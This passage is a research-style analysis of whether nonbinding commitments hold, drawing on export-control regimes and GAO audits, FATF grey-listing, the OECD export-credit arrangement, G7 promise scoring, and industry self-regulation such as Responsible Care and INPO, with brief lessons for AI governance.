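| Russia: to sell India fuel for Tarapur, 2001–2006 | Nearly all members, until the United States wanted trade with India | Reinterpretation of the safety exception, with a pause from 2004 |
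| The United States, France and Russia: to open nuclear trade with India, 2005–2008 | Several other members, which gave way under American pressure | Negotiated exception |
| China: to sell Pakistan more reactors, from 2010 | The United States, by formal objection | Reinterpretation of the exception for existing contracts |
| The United States: to export large drones more freely, 2020 | Other members, by withholding consensus | Reinterpretation of the missile rules |

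No government in these cases announced that it was breaking its commitment. The clearest breaches usually involved companies or smugglers. In 1995, for instance, officials in Jordan intercepted a shipment to Iraq of guidance parts from Russian submarine missiles, and an American investigation concluded that the Russian government had not approved the transfer. Governments that wanted to make a sale preferred to find an exception or negotiate one. This shows that they cared about appearing to comply, but a member that always finds an exception still makes the same exports and only explains them differently.

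American pressure accounts for the two cases of restraint better than membership does. Russia was not yet a member when it scaled back the engine contract, and France yielded to a direct American request. American threats and offers worked best on governments that wanted something only the United States could give them. The United States got Israel to promise to follow the guidelines by threatening sanctions and the loss of defense business. North Korea, already isolated and dependent on missile sales for hard currency, kept selling despite American pressure. China's case is less clear. It pledged to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, sometimes in exchange for the lifting of sanctions, but Chinese firms continued to supply missile technology to several countries.

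The regimes and American power partly overlap as explanations. The guidelines gave the United States a standard that other governments had accepted, so it could present its objection to the Indian contract as the judgment of the whole group. That probably made it easier for the United States to apply pressure and for the government under pressure to defend concessions at home. But if restraint depends on one powerful member's willingness to enforce it, restraint should weaken when that member wants to make the sale itself. The exemption for India and the new reading of the drone rules both fit that prediction.

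## Official audits of information sharing among members

Most of what the regimes do, such as exchanging denial notifications, never becomes a diplomatic dispute. In *Nonproliferation* (2002), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, audited how well members of all four regimes shared such information.

### What the auditors could see

The auditors worked from August 2001 to September 2002. They obtained lists of the denial notifications that members had sent to each regime, along with Wassenaar's reports of approved sales. They also interviewed officials of eight foreign governments, and five governments, including Russia's, answered questions in writing.

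The auditors had no access to other countries' licensing records, so they knew how many denials a foreign government had reported but not how many it had issued. The United States was the only country for which they could calculate the share of denials reported.

GAO requested all regime documents through the State Department, whose reporting was part of the audit. It narrowed its first request after the department complained about the size. One office then delivered its documents by December 2001, but delays at the others continued for seven more months. The department also refused to show GAO its draft reports to Congress on other countries' compliance with arms control commitments, including those under the MTCR. GAO therefore warned that it could not fully assess whether members kept their commitments.

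### Few reporters and many silent members

The lists contained 951 denial notifications, 66 percent of them from three countries. The United States had sent a large share, but the other countries' names were classified. Depending on the regime, 45 to 65 percent of members had never reported a denial.

A member that reported no denials may still have followed the rules. Officials suggested that some members received few applications for controlled goods or had not refused any. Several governments, including those of Australia, France and Japan, also discouraged exporters from applying for licenses they were unlikely to get. This discouragement stops the sale but produces no denial to report, so the other members never learn that a suspicious buyer is looking for a supplier. Weak national law could also leave a member with no denials to report. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no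 export controls on dual-use goods until June 2000, so before then it had no licenses for such goods to refuse.

Later US figures suggest that a small exporter could easily have had no denials to report. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2012), an audit of drone exports, identified 1,412 US license applications for drone technology over six years. Officials denied 39 of them, just under 3 percent, and returned another 124 without a decision. At that rate of denial, a country that received 20 applications would have a better than even chance of denying none, while one that received 200 would almost certainly deny at least one. The 2002 auditors did not know how many applications each member had received, so they could not distinguish small exporters from members withholding information. An analysis of one regime's reporting in 2000 had recommended finding out why members sent so few notices, but the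 auditors saw no evidence that the regime had done so.

### Late notices, and a misquoted figure

Wassenaar was the only regime with deadlines. Its members were supposed to report refused exports of the more sensitive dual-use goods within 60 days. They were supposed to report refusals for the other goods, about three-quarters of the list, in batches every six months. From 1997 to 2001, members met these deadlines about 36 percent of the time. That figure is only approximate, as Wassenaar's secretariat objected that it was still entering past notices into a new database and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed.

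The chair of one regime told the auditors that even a month's delay in reporting a refused export gave the buyer more than enough time to find another source. American reports were late partly because the government waited until exporters had finished or given up their appeals. In August 2002, Commerce Department officials proposed notifying the regimes as soon as the government told an exporter that it intended to refuse the export.

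For the other three regimes, the auditors could not measure delay. Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave the date they refused a sale, while others gave the date they sent the notice. The State Department's records for the MTCR gave only the month of each denial.

The Arms Control Association misreports these findings in its profile of the MTCR. It says the auditors found that 65 percent of that regime's members failed to report denials on time, but GAO did not identify the regime with the 65 percent figure, and the figure refers to members that had never reported a denial. The association also says that slow or missing reports continue, but cites no data.

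### The 27 American denials

The auditors could compare license denials with reports to the Australia Group for only one country, the United States. Starting in 1996, it denied 27 licenses to export goods on the group's list to countries such as China, India and Syria, and reported none of these denials to the group. (The period ends in 2001 in the audit's summary and in 2002 in its main text.) Fifteen of the denials involved chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents.

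The State Department said it had no duty to report these refusals because the government had made them for reasons other than preventing chemical and biological weapons. Officials of the group's secretariat disagreed, saying that members should report every refusal of a listed item. The department's documents showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the applications for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and the department could not explain why it had not reported those.

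Commercial temptation is an unlikely explanation, because the United States had already given up the sales, and reporting the denials would have made it harder for competitors to take the business. A shortage of expertise is also unlikely, since the United States reported denials to the other three regimes in the same period. A disputed rule and careless administration fit the facts better. This gives some support to the managerial theory's point about unclear rules, but not to its point about a lack of means. It does not explain why so many other members reported nothing.

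### Why nobody could check the no-undercut rule

Suppose Canada refuses to sell a chemical reactor vessel to a trading company and notifies the Australia Group, and Italy later approves a similar sale to the same company without consulting Canada. Canada would probably never find out, because the group collected no information about approvals. Members that followed the consultation rule would reveal their plans, but the group's records would not show when a member broke it.

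The same was true of the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Wassenaar has no such rule, but it did collect approvals every six months. These were too aggregated for American officials to identify the goods or the recipients.

In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group report their approvals. Some members worried about disclosing proprietary information. One State Department official thought the data were unnecessary because members were "self-policing" and the rule depended on trust. On October 11 a senior department official called for more sharing of approvals so that members could monitor the rule, but five days later, in its written response to the audit, the department questioned whether sharing them was useful.

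Denial notices can therefore help governments coordinate when they already want to refuse dangerous buyers. But a system that circulates only refusals does little to raise the chance that members will discover a secret sale, and the repeated-game theory depends on that chance.

### Paper files and electronic systems

Once a member had sent in a notice, its speed depended on the regime.

| Regime | How it distributed notices in 2002 | How long distribution took |
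|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Electronically | 2 days on average |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Electronically, for most members since January 2002 | Unknown |
| Australia Group | On paper | Distributed weekly |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | On paper | Distributed monthly |

State Department officials took minutes to retrieve the notices that the auditors wanted from the two electronic systems, but six months to retrieve those from the two paper-based regimes. They had to search the paper files by hand, and new staff could not find what absent colleagues had filed. A licensing officer checking a single buyer in the paper files might have been quicker, but would still have had little chance of spotting a pattern. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's system let officials search for buyers that had approached several members in turn. The electronic forms also made members fill in the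 same fields, so their notices were easier to compare.

Commerce Department officials had security concerns about putting classified information from the two paper-based regimes on an electronic network. The MTCR nevertheless adopted a protected electronic database in 2006 or 2007, according to SIPRI (2022). The database should have removed the monthly wait, but governments could still submit their denials late or not at all.

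### Was any of this serious?

The State Department replied that the audit "did not reveal any shortcomings of nonproliferation significance." It argued that members other than Russia did not contribute significantly to the spread of weapons, and that weapons programs mostly had to buy from nonmembers such as China and North Korea, whose goods were often of lower quality. It knew of no buyer that had obtained controlled goods from a member because of a delay in adopting a change to the common list. It considered discussions of front companies, brokers and procurement trends more valuable than exchanging licensing decisions.

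GAO answered that the group's inability to stop Russia from sending nuclear fuel to India was a major shortcoming in itself. It added that no regime systematically tracked how long members took to adopt list changes, so the department could not show that delays had done no harm. The European Union had adopted Wassenaar's December 2000 changes within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. The auditors agreed that wider discussions were useful but regarded licensing data as the basis for them.

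The auditors made the stronger argument about the evidence. The department's own diplomacy also suggests that Russia was not the only member proposing doubtful exports. From 1998 to 2002, the department sent at least 34 formal diplomatic notes to 11 other members, asking whether exports they proposed were consistent with their commitments. But the auditors did not identify any dangerous sale that a late or missing notice had caused. The Russian case is weak evidence that such notices cause dangerous sales, because 32 of 34 members had the information in time to declare the shipment inconsistent with Russia's commitments the month before it took place, and the sale still went ahead.

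### What changed after 2002

The State Department promised to consider the auditors' recommendations in a review that the president had ordered. Boese reported in *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak* that several State Department and White House officials had not heard of this review. The department kept citing a National Security Council study for some time before confirming that the council had never completed it. GAO closed all three of its recommendations as not implemented: a strategy to strengthen the regimes, prompt reporting of every relevant American denial, and criteria for judging whether the regimes worked.

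Later audits covered narrower subjects but found similar gaps. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2007) examined efforts against nuclear smuggling networks, such as the one run by A. Q. Khan, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. The IAEA had not adopted a US-backed recommendation that member states give it export data to help detect secret nuclear activities. Several US agencies could not easily tell which of their enforcement cases involved nuclear proliferation. This must also have made it harder for them to share what they knew. The auditors called the State Department's cooperation with the audit "erratic" and said it had delayed their work by several months.

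The 2012 audit of drone exports found that the State Department's licensing database could not reliably identify drone technology. American officials said that gaps in the licensing data made it harder to analyze denied applications for signs of suspicious buying. Better communication among members could not have fixed this failure of national record-keeping.

SIPRI gives a mixed picture of more recent practice in the MTCR. Many governments present at its information-exchange meetings, sometimes sharing highly classified intelligence, though the discussions have concentrated on a few countries' missile programs. Only a limited number present at the meetings of licensing and enforcement officials. Some governments do not send such officials, or send policy staff without relevant experience, and some cite the cost. No member volunteered to chair the regime in 2010–11 or 2018–19, so it had no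 host for its annual plenary. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes members as regularly exchanging licensing information, including denials, though this does not mean that they share all of it.

### From information to decisions

To learn whether a denial notice changed a decision, an auditor would need to know whether the refused buyer applied to a second government, whether officials there saw the notice and consulted the first government, and what they decided. As of 2002, nobody had assembled this information. Neither the regimes nor the governments the auditors contacted had explicit criteria for assessing effectiveness, although they asserted that the regimes were effective.

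The State Department's diplomatic protests came closer to a test of whether the regimes constrain their members, because each concerned a particular export. The department gave the auditors about 100 protests from 1998 to 2002, although officials elsewhere in the government estimated that the United States had sent about that many to MTCR members in 2001 alone. The department could not say how many protests it had sent in total or whether the export in each case had gone ahead.

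The 2012 audit provides some evidence that sharing information had an effect. From 2005 to 2011, the United States sent about 70 diplomatic cables on drone technology to some 20 governments and the MTCR, and GAO found that several countries took action in response. But the cables were direct American requests, and some concerned goods that no regime controlled. The governments may have acted because they learned something new or because the United States asked. The audits establish that members shared information, though unevenly. They provide little evidence that a denial notice by itself changed another member's decision.

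## Peer review and reputation in other nonbinding agreements between governments

No supplier regime regularly examines and grades each member, so evidence on whether this works has to come from other fields. Governments grade one another's laws against money laundering, warn one another before offering unusually cheap export loans, and make summit promises that university researchers score. None of these arrangements is a treaty, and they differ greatly in what happens to a government that falls short.

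### How a bad review leads to a public listing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards for fighting money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards. The standards are not legally binding, and the FATF promotes them mainly through peer review, which it calls mutual evaluation.

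*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the review procedure of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Member governments volunteer experts, and a team of about five, including specialists in law, finance and policing, examines the country's laws and then visits for about ten working days. The country has to show that it meets the standards. Over at least the next 27 weeks, the team drafts a report and argues over it with the country, and all the members meet to settle the final text, which the FATF publishes. The report grades technical compliance (whether the right laws and institutions exist) and effectiveness (whether they work). According to the FATF (2022), the follow-up is meant to apply "sufficient peer pressure and accountability."

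A country with tolerable grades reports on its progress after three years, while one with serious failings has about a year to improve. If that country does too little, the FATF agrees on an action plan with it and adds it to the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, which the FATF updates every February, June and October. The country comes off the list once it has completed the plan, inspectors have confirmed this on a visit, and the members agree by consensus.

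On October 30, 2026, the FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. It also warned Vietnam about slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate "black list". The FATF asks all governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply extra checks for Myanmar.

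The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors penalize listed countries, a process that Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls market enforcement. Regulators fine banks that fail to check who their customers are, and Morse puts these fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore look harder at risky customers, judging risk partly by country. When the FATF lists a country, that country's banks and companies may face delays, higher charges, or the loss of the foreign banks that handle their international payments. They then press their government to get the country off the list. In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform.

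The standards are nonbinding, but this penalty depends on national laws that bind banks. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit tells American financial institutions to consider each new list when they review their procedures, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.

### What listing changed

About 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 had them some six years later. None of the countries that the FATF began listing in 2010 had such a law in 2009, but almost all passed one within five years of being listed, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Morse found that listed countries were eight times as likely as others to adopt such a law. By June 2016 the FATF had listed 57 countries and removed 46, nearly all of them after significant policy changes.

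The selection effect that makes the supplier regimes look more effective than they are is less of a problem here, because the FATF lists countries for having weak laws. Listed countries did have more room to improve, and their action plans specified what to change. But without the list, so many governments with no such law would probably not all have passed one in the same few years.

How much money listed countries lose is much less certain. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP when the FATF listed a country, based on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Lagarda and Verastegui, using more recent data from 86 countries, put the fall at only 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Because banks might have reacted earlier to news of a bad review, they also looked for a sudden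 change at the moment of publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost, perhaps because foreign banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

The evidence on bank lending is weaker. Morse estimated that listing cut international bank lending to a country by about 15 percent, but because of missing data, that sample included only ten listed countries. When the missing countries are added, the estimate falls to under 3 percent and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Banks also consult dozens of other risk lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, so they may learn little from the grey list. However, Collin and colleagues, whose work Kida and Paetzold review, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer international payments, while the number they sent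 did not consistently change, as one would expect if foreign banks were becoming more cautious.

The financial penalty is therefore probably real but smaller than the early estimates. Fear of it could still explain the new laws, because a finance minister who expects foreign banks to pull out has reason to act whether or not they would.

### Laws on paper

A government can pass a law to get off the FATF's list and then barely enforce it. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still carry economic costs. Banks can also be lax in countries with good laws. Researchers who posed as suspicious customers found banks willing to serve them, including in the major financial centers, and mentioning the FATF's rules made no significant difference.

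Defenders of the FATF can reply that its reviewers now grade results as well as laws. In the current round of evaluations, which began in 2024, the FATF gives countries three years to fix the problems reviewers find, and its follow-up focuses on specific actions. Laws also matter even where prosecutions are rare. Morse points out that it is harder to extradite someone for financing terrorism from a country where that is not a crime.

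Morse also finds that countries suffer fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after adopting comprehensive laws, but warns that this may be a selection effect, since a worried government might pass a law and take other precautions too. Little good data exists on money laundering, and reviewers do not agree on what an effective system looks like.

The reply shows that the FATF has recognized the problem, but not that it has solved it. The best evidence for its influence concerns whether a law exists, which is the easiest thing for a reviewer to check and among the easiest for a government to change. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results are about financial pressure, not about whether crime fell.

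### Export credits and the right to match

Governments often help their exporters by lending to foreign buyers on easy terms or guaranteeing banks' loans to those buyers. If one government offers cheaper loans, its rivals are tempted to do the same, and all of them end up subsidizing the buyers. The main exporting countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have limited this competition since 1978 through an informal agreement, the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits. The Arrangement sets the most generous terms members may offer, according to OECD's *Export credits*.

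Where the rules allow a member to depart from the standard terms, it must notify the other members before committing itself, and they may then match its offer. Suppose France and Germany are competing to sell turbines, the buyer needs to borrow $100 million, and the standard minimum interest rate is 5 percent. France decides to offer 3 percent, which would cost it about $2 million in the first year. It notifies Germany, which also offers 3 percent. The buyer is again choosing between the turbines themselves, and the discount has given France no advantage. If France expects Germany to match its rate, it has little reason to offer the discount.

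Repeated-game theory predicts restraint under these conditions because advance notice, if members give it honestly, exposes cheaters before they can profit. Retaliation is also much easier than in a supplier regime, since Germany can punish France by lending at a low rate on one contract without endangering anyone.

In *Disciplining trade finance*, Moravcsik (1989) judged the arrangement a success. Subsidized trade finance had been one of the most widely used tools of export promotion for two decades, so the members' restraint is hard to explain by a selection effect in which only governments with little wish to subsidize joined. But the members also shared an interest in saving public money, and the threat of matching subsidies made it safe for each of them to hold back. Binding World Trade Organization rules on subsidies now also support the arrangement, though they do not cover services.

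Competition from nonmembers has since strained the arrangement. By 2017 the two largest providers of export credit were China and India, both nonmembers, according to ECDPM's *Using official export support in a crisis*. Members responded by using the flexibility in the rules and setting up programs outside them, such as investment insurance and lending by development banks. Business covered by the arrangement has declined since 2012. *Will OECD governments avoid the path towards a new credit war*, a paper from Denmark's export credit agency, EKF, warned of a return to the subsidy race of the 1970s. After years of talks, according to Atkins's *Coming to an Arrangement*, the members agreed in March 2023 on reforms meant to keep them competitive with China and India.

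Most of this was within the rules. A government that moves its support into a program the arrangement does not cover can still comply fully, even as the arrangement constrains it less and less. An auditor who checked only the covered loans would miss the change.

### Scoring summit promises

G7 leaders make dozens of promises at each annual summit and have no formal way to enforce them. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, scores how well members keep a selection of these promises. The scorers are outsiders, so this is not strictly peer review, but it gives every government a public grade.

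The G7 Research Group gives each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. In 2025, the leaders said they were "resolute in exploring all options to maximize pressure on Russia." The group's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026) gave Canada, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the European Union +1 on this commitment, France and Japan 0, and the United States −1. The average is +0.5, which the group converts to 75 percent on a scale where −1 is 0 percent and +1 is 100 percent. If every member did half of what it promised, the score would be 50 percent.

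The average score for all subjects and years is 78 percent, and promises about AI since 2018 have averaged 92 percent. Scores have tended to rise. *G7 France*, a collection on the 2026 summit, reports that trade promises averaged 52 percent from 1975 to 2003 and 78 percent from 2004 to 2024. Clean50's *Climate Diplomacy in an Age of Crisis* gives 92 percent for the 2024 summit as a whole.

These figures don't measure how much the promises changed what governments did. A government gets +1 for doing what it said, even if it had already decided to do it. The promise on Russia committed members only to be resolute in "exploring" options, so any government already planning sanctions could keep it without changing its plans. The one trade promise that the group assessed from the same summit was more concrete, to establish markets for critical minerals based on common standards, and it had scored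 only 25 percent six months later. Two promises are too few to prove much, and six months is a short time to build a market, but the comparison suggests that a government can get a better score by promising only to explore options.

This is the problem of shallow commitments that Downs and colleagues described. The average could have risen because governments became more reliable or because their promises became easier. The researchers also assessed only 20 of the 148 promises made in 2025, choosing them partly by the host's priorities, so the average may not represent the rest. A sister group scores G20 leaders' promises in much the same way, and its scores have the same weaknesses.

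### Does reputation do anything by itself?

| | Who reviews | What becomes public | Who reacts to a failing | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Experts from other governments | Graded reports and lists of failing countries | Banks and investors, then local business | Around the time of listing |
| Export-credit arrangement | Rival governments | Little, since notices go to members | Rivals, by matching the offer | Before the contract is signed |
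| G7 promises | University researchers | A score for each member on each selected promise | Journalists and campaigners, if anyone | Six months to a year after the summit |

Members have most clearly changed their conduct in the first two arrangements, where somebody imposes a penalty. To find out whether reputation also matters, we need cases in which a government gets a bad review but no other penalty.

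The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides some evidence on whether a bad review changes what countries do when it doesn't lead to listing. Morse's statistical appendix covers 137 countries and separates those that the FATF listed from those that got bad enough grades to qualify but were not listed. The second group passed laws against terrorist financing about as fast as other unlisted countries. FATF members were not reliably faster than nonmembers either. The margins of error are wide, and a bad review alone could have as much as doubled or halved a country's chance of passing these laws. In the same analysis, listing multiplied that chance by about nine.

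Germany and Brazil fit this pattern. Both belong to the FATF and undergo its reviews, and neither was on the list. Morse notes that they were much slower to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries. Peer disapproval was apparently not enough to make them act quickly.

Listing might also work partly through embarrassment, in which case it should influence even countries that do little business with foreign banks. The appendix estimates how the effect of listing changes with a country's integration into international markets. Extending those estimates to the least integrated countries on its charts suggests that listing still made them roughly 1.5 to 4 times as likely to pass a law, compared with about 6 to 10 times for countries at the zero point of the integration scale. These figures are rough because few countries are so poorly integrated. The remaining effect could come from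 reputation, but it could also come from American pressure, fear of the black list, or the help of an action plan that specifies which law to pass.

Members of the export credit arrangement moved support into programs outside it, where rivals no longer received notice or had an agreed right to match their terms. A reputation for restraint was not valuable enough on its own to deter them, although they could plausibly say that China had left them no choice.

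G7 promises would be the best case for testing whether scoring governments leads them to keep more promises, because members face almost no penalty for breaking them. But the existing scores can't show this, because every member is scored every year and there is no unscored government for comparison. The researchers could run a better test by choosing some promises at random just after a summit, telling governments which ones they would score, and later checking whether governments had kept those more often than the rest.

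Until someone runs such a test, the evidence favors the view that peer review works mainly by giving others information they can act on. That is discouraging for the supplier regimes, which keep most of their information confidential and have no banks to act on it. Banks avoid listed countries to protect themselves from fines, but a government that wants missile parts has good reason to seek out a supplier known for breaking the rules.

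## Studies of industry self-regulation

Most AI safety commitments come from companies. Companies in other dangerous industries have made similar promises, usually after an accident at one firm turned the public against all of them. The best-studied case is the US chemical industry, because its plants report their pollution every year and the many firms that never joined its self-regulation scheme give researchers a comparison group.

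### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

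The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had six codes containing over 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. The industry association's policy was to expel persistent violators, but it had never expelled a member.

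Supporters of self-regulation programs expect them to work through embarrassment, new values and shared know-how. Economists more often expect adverse selection, in which a program attracts the firms with the worst records. These firms gain more from a respectable label than firms with good records do, and if outsiders can't tell members apart, the label protects the worst of them.

### Dirtier firms joined and improved more slowly

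King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

Adverse selection did occur. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong, as were large firms and firms with well-known names. Members' scores improved more slowly than nonmembers' after 1990, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

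A second comparison is more damaging to the program. Before 1990, the association's members had been cutting their emissions about as fast as other firms. After 1990, nonmembers' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. The gap remained significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. They suggest that the program may have helped mainly by turning critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with nonmembers understates the program's benefit to the public, but the program still did little to change its members.

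Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to remove the effect of self-selection. Their method relies on the fact that a whole firm joins, while pollution differs from plant to plant. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strict local rules in New Jersey. It has to clean up there anyway, so joining costs it less, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can then see whether membership changed pollution in Louisiana. (The method would fail if Dow took its New Jersey improvements to Louisiana, but in this example that would make the program look better than it was.)

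By this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. One explanation is that firms used membership as a substitute for cleaning up.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version based on 2,735 plants, found no statistically reliable average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. In a simple comparison, members polluted about 20 percent more per employee than nonmembers, but correcting for self-selection reduced the gap to 3 to 5 percent, so most of it came from which firms joined. The selection effect in the supplier regimes is in the opposite direction. In both versions, the program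 did not noticeably reduce pollution.

### Accidents may have been different

The same two researchers reached a much more favorable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, or 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members with similar nonmembers, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would avoid $180 million a year in losses.

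The two methods give such different estimates that the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the program plausibly did more to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Cutting legal emissions costs the company money and mostly benefits its neighbors. If this explanation is right, companies followed the parts of the program that also served their own interests, as the theory of shallow commitments predicts.

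### What outside certification added

By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Critics also doubted the companies' self-assessments. The association therefore announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. In a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that auditors visit headquarters and plants, and that companies must renew their certificates every three years.

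Two studies found no statistically significant effect from this change, which looks like the remedy King and Lenox had recommended. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, with nonmembers as the comparison group. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied a similar test to accidents at 1,136 plants.

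Certification may have had some effect despite these results. Companies may have started preparing when the association announced the change in 2002, and a comparison that begins in 2005 would miss some of that improvement. The likelier explanation for the results is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, while the program still set no emissions level for it to meet.

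Certification has a better record under ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the Responsible Care audits were modeled. The two studies of that standard that Vidovic and colleagues consider most systematic both found that plants certified by outside auditors cut pollution more than other plants did. However, firms choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already have been planning to improve.

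BP's record shows that safety monitoring can miss serious risks. According to the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Federal investigators found that managers had tracked and rewarded the prevention of personal injuries, such as slips and sprains, but neglected the risk of explosions. An independent expert, whose job did not include offshore drilling, then monitored BP's American refineries and reported that they had met virtually all their safety milestones for 2009 on time. In April 2010, a BP offshore well blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers.

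### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The companies that ran other American reactors realized that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Rees (1994) gave the first in-depth account of this effort in *Hostages of Each Other* and judged it a surprising success.

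INPO sends a team of about 20 people to a plant and reports its assessment to the company. It then announces every plant's grade at a conference of utility chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant could destroy. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, output and incidents. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how managers can compare the three reactors at one station, or their company with the whole industry.

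A bad assessment can also cost money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that operators insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer that its own customers own, and that only INPO members can buy its policies. INPO's inspections influence what each operator pays. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and favors a similar arrangement for AI developers.)

If 25 operators insure one another equally and one causes a $500 million loss, each pays $20 million. The other 24 therefore have a strong reason to watch the careless operator, but that operator has less reason to be careful because it pays only a twenty-fifth of the damage. Inspections, and premiums based on their results, keep the pool from rewarding carelessness.

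INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke an operator's license. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

People in the industry give the regulator less credit. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to harsh but private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, and plays down federal authority and penalties. The chairman of one utility called the chief executives' involvement the key. The two explanations are compatible, since executives may respond to their peers partly because they know the regulator could learn of a bad grade. The private reviews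 would probably have worked less well without that possibility, given that Responsible Care also relied on meetings where companies could embarrass laggards.

### How good the nuclear and aviation evidence is

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90 percent of the time in the three years before 2010. This large improvement is in reliability, which also earns the operators money, and it reflects the risk of a meltdown only indirectly. Regulators also became stricter after the accident, which may explain some of the change. Every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no nonmembers for comparison, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in other concentrated industries. The case for INPO therefore rests on history and expert judgment rather than on data from thousands of plants, like the case against Responsible Care.

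*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories to draw lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation. It concludes that industry groups have been key to improving safety in both industries, and that similar groups could help govern frontier AI by drawing on companies' expertise and resources.

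Industry, labor and government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes the safety of flying to shared safety data and an understanding that airlines do not compete on safety. Airlines have reason to cooperate, because passengers fly less after a fatal crash, whichever airline was responsible. But government was part of the team from the start, so aviation is weak evidence of what companies would do by themselves.

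### Which conditions made the difference

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members share the cost of one member's accident | Through the industry's reputation | Through reputation, legal liability and insurance |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then audits of management systems | Regular plant visits by expert teams |
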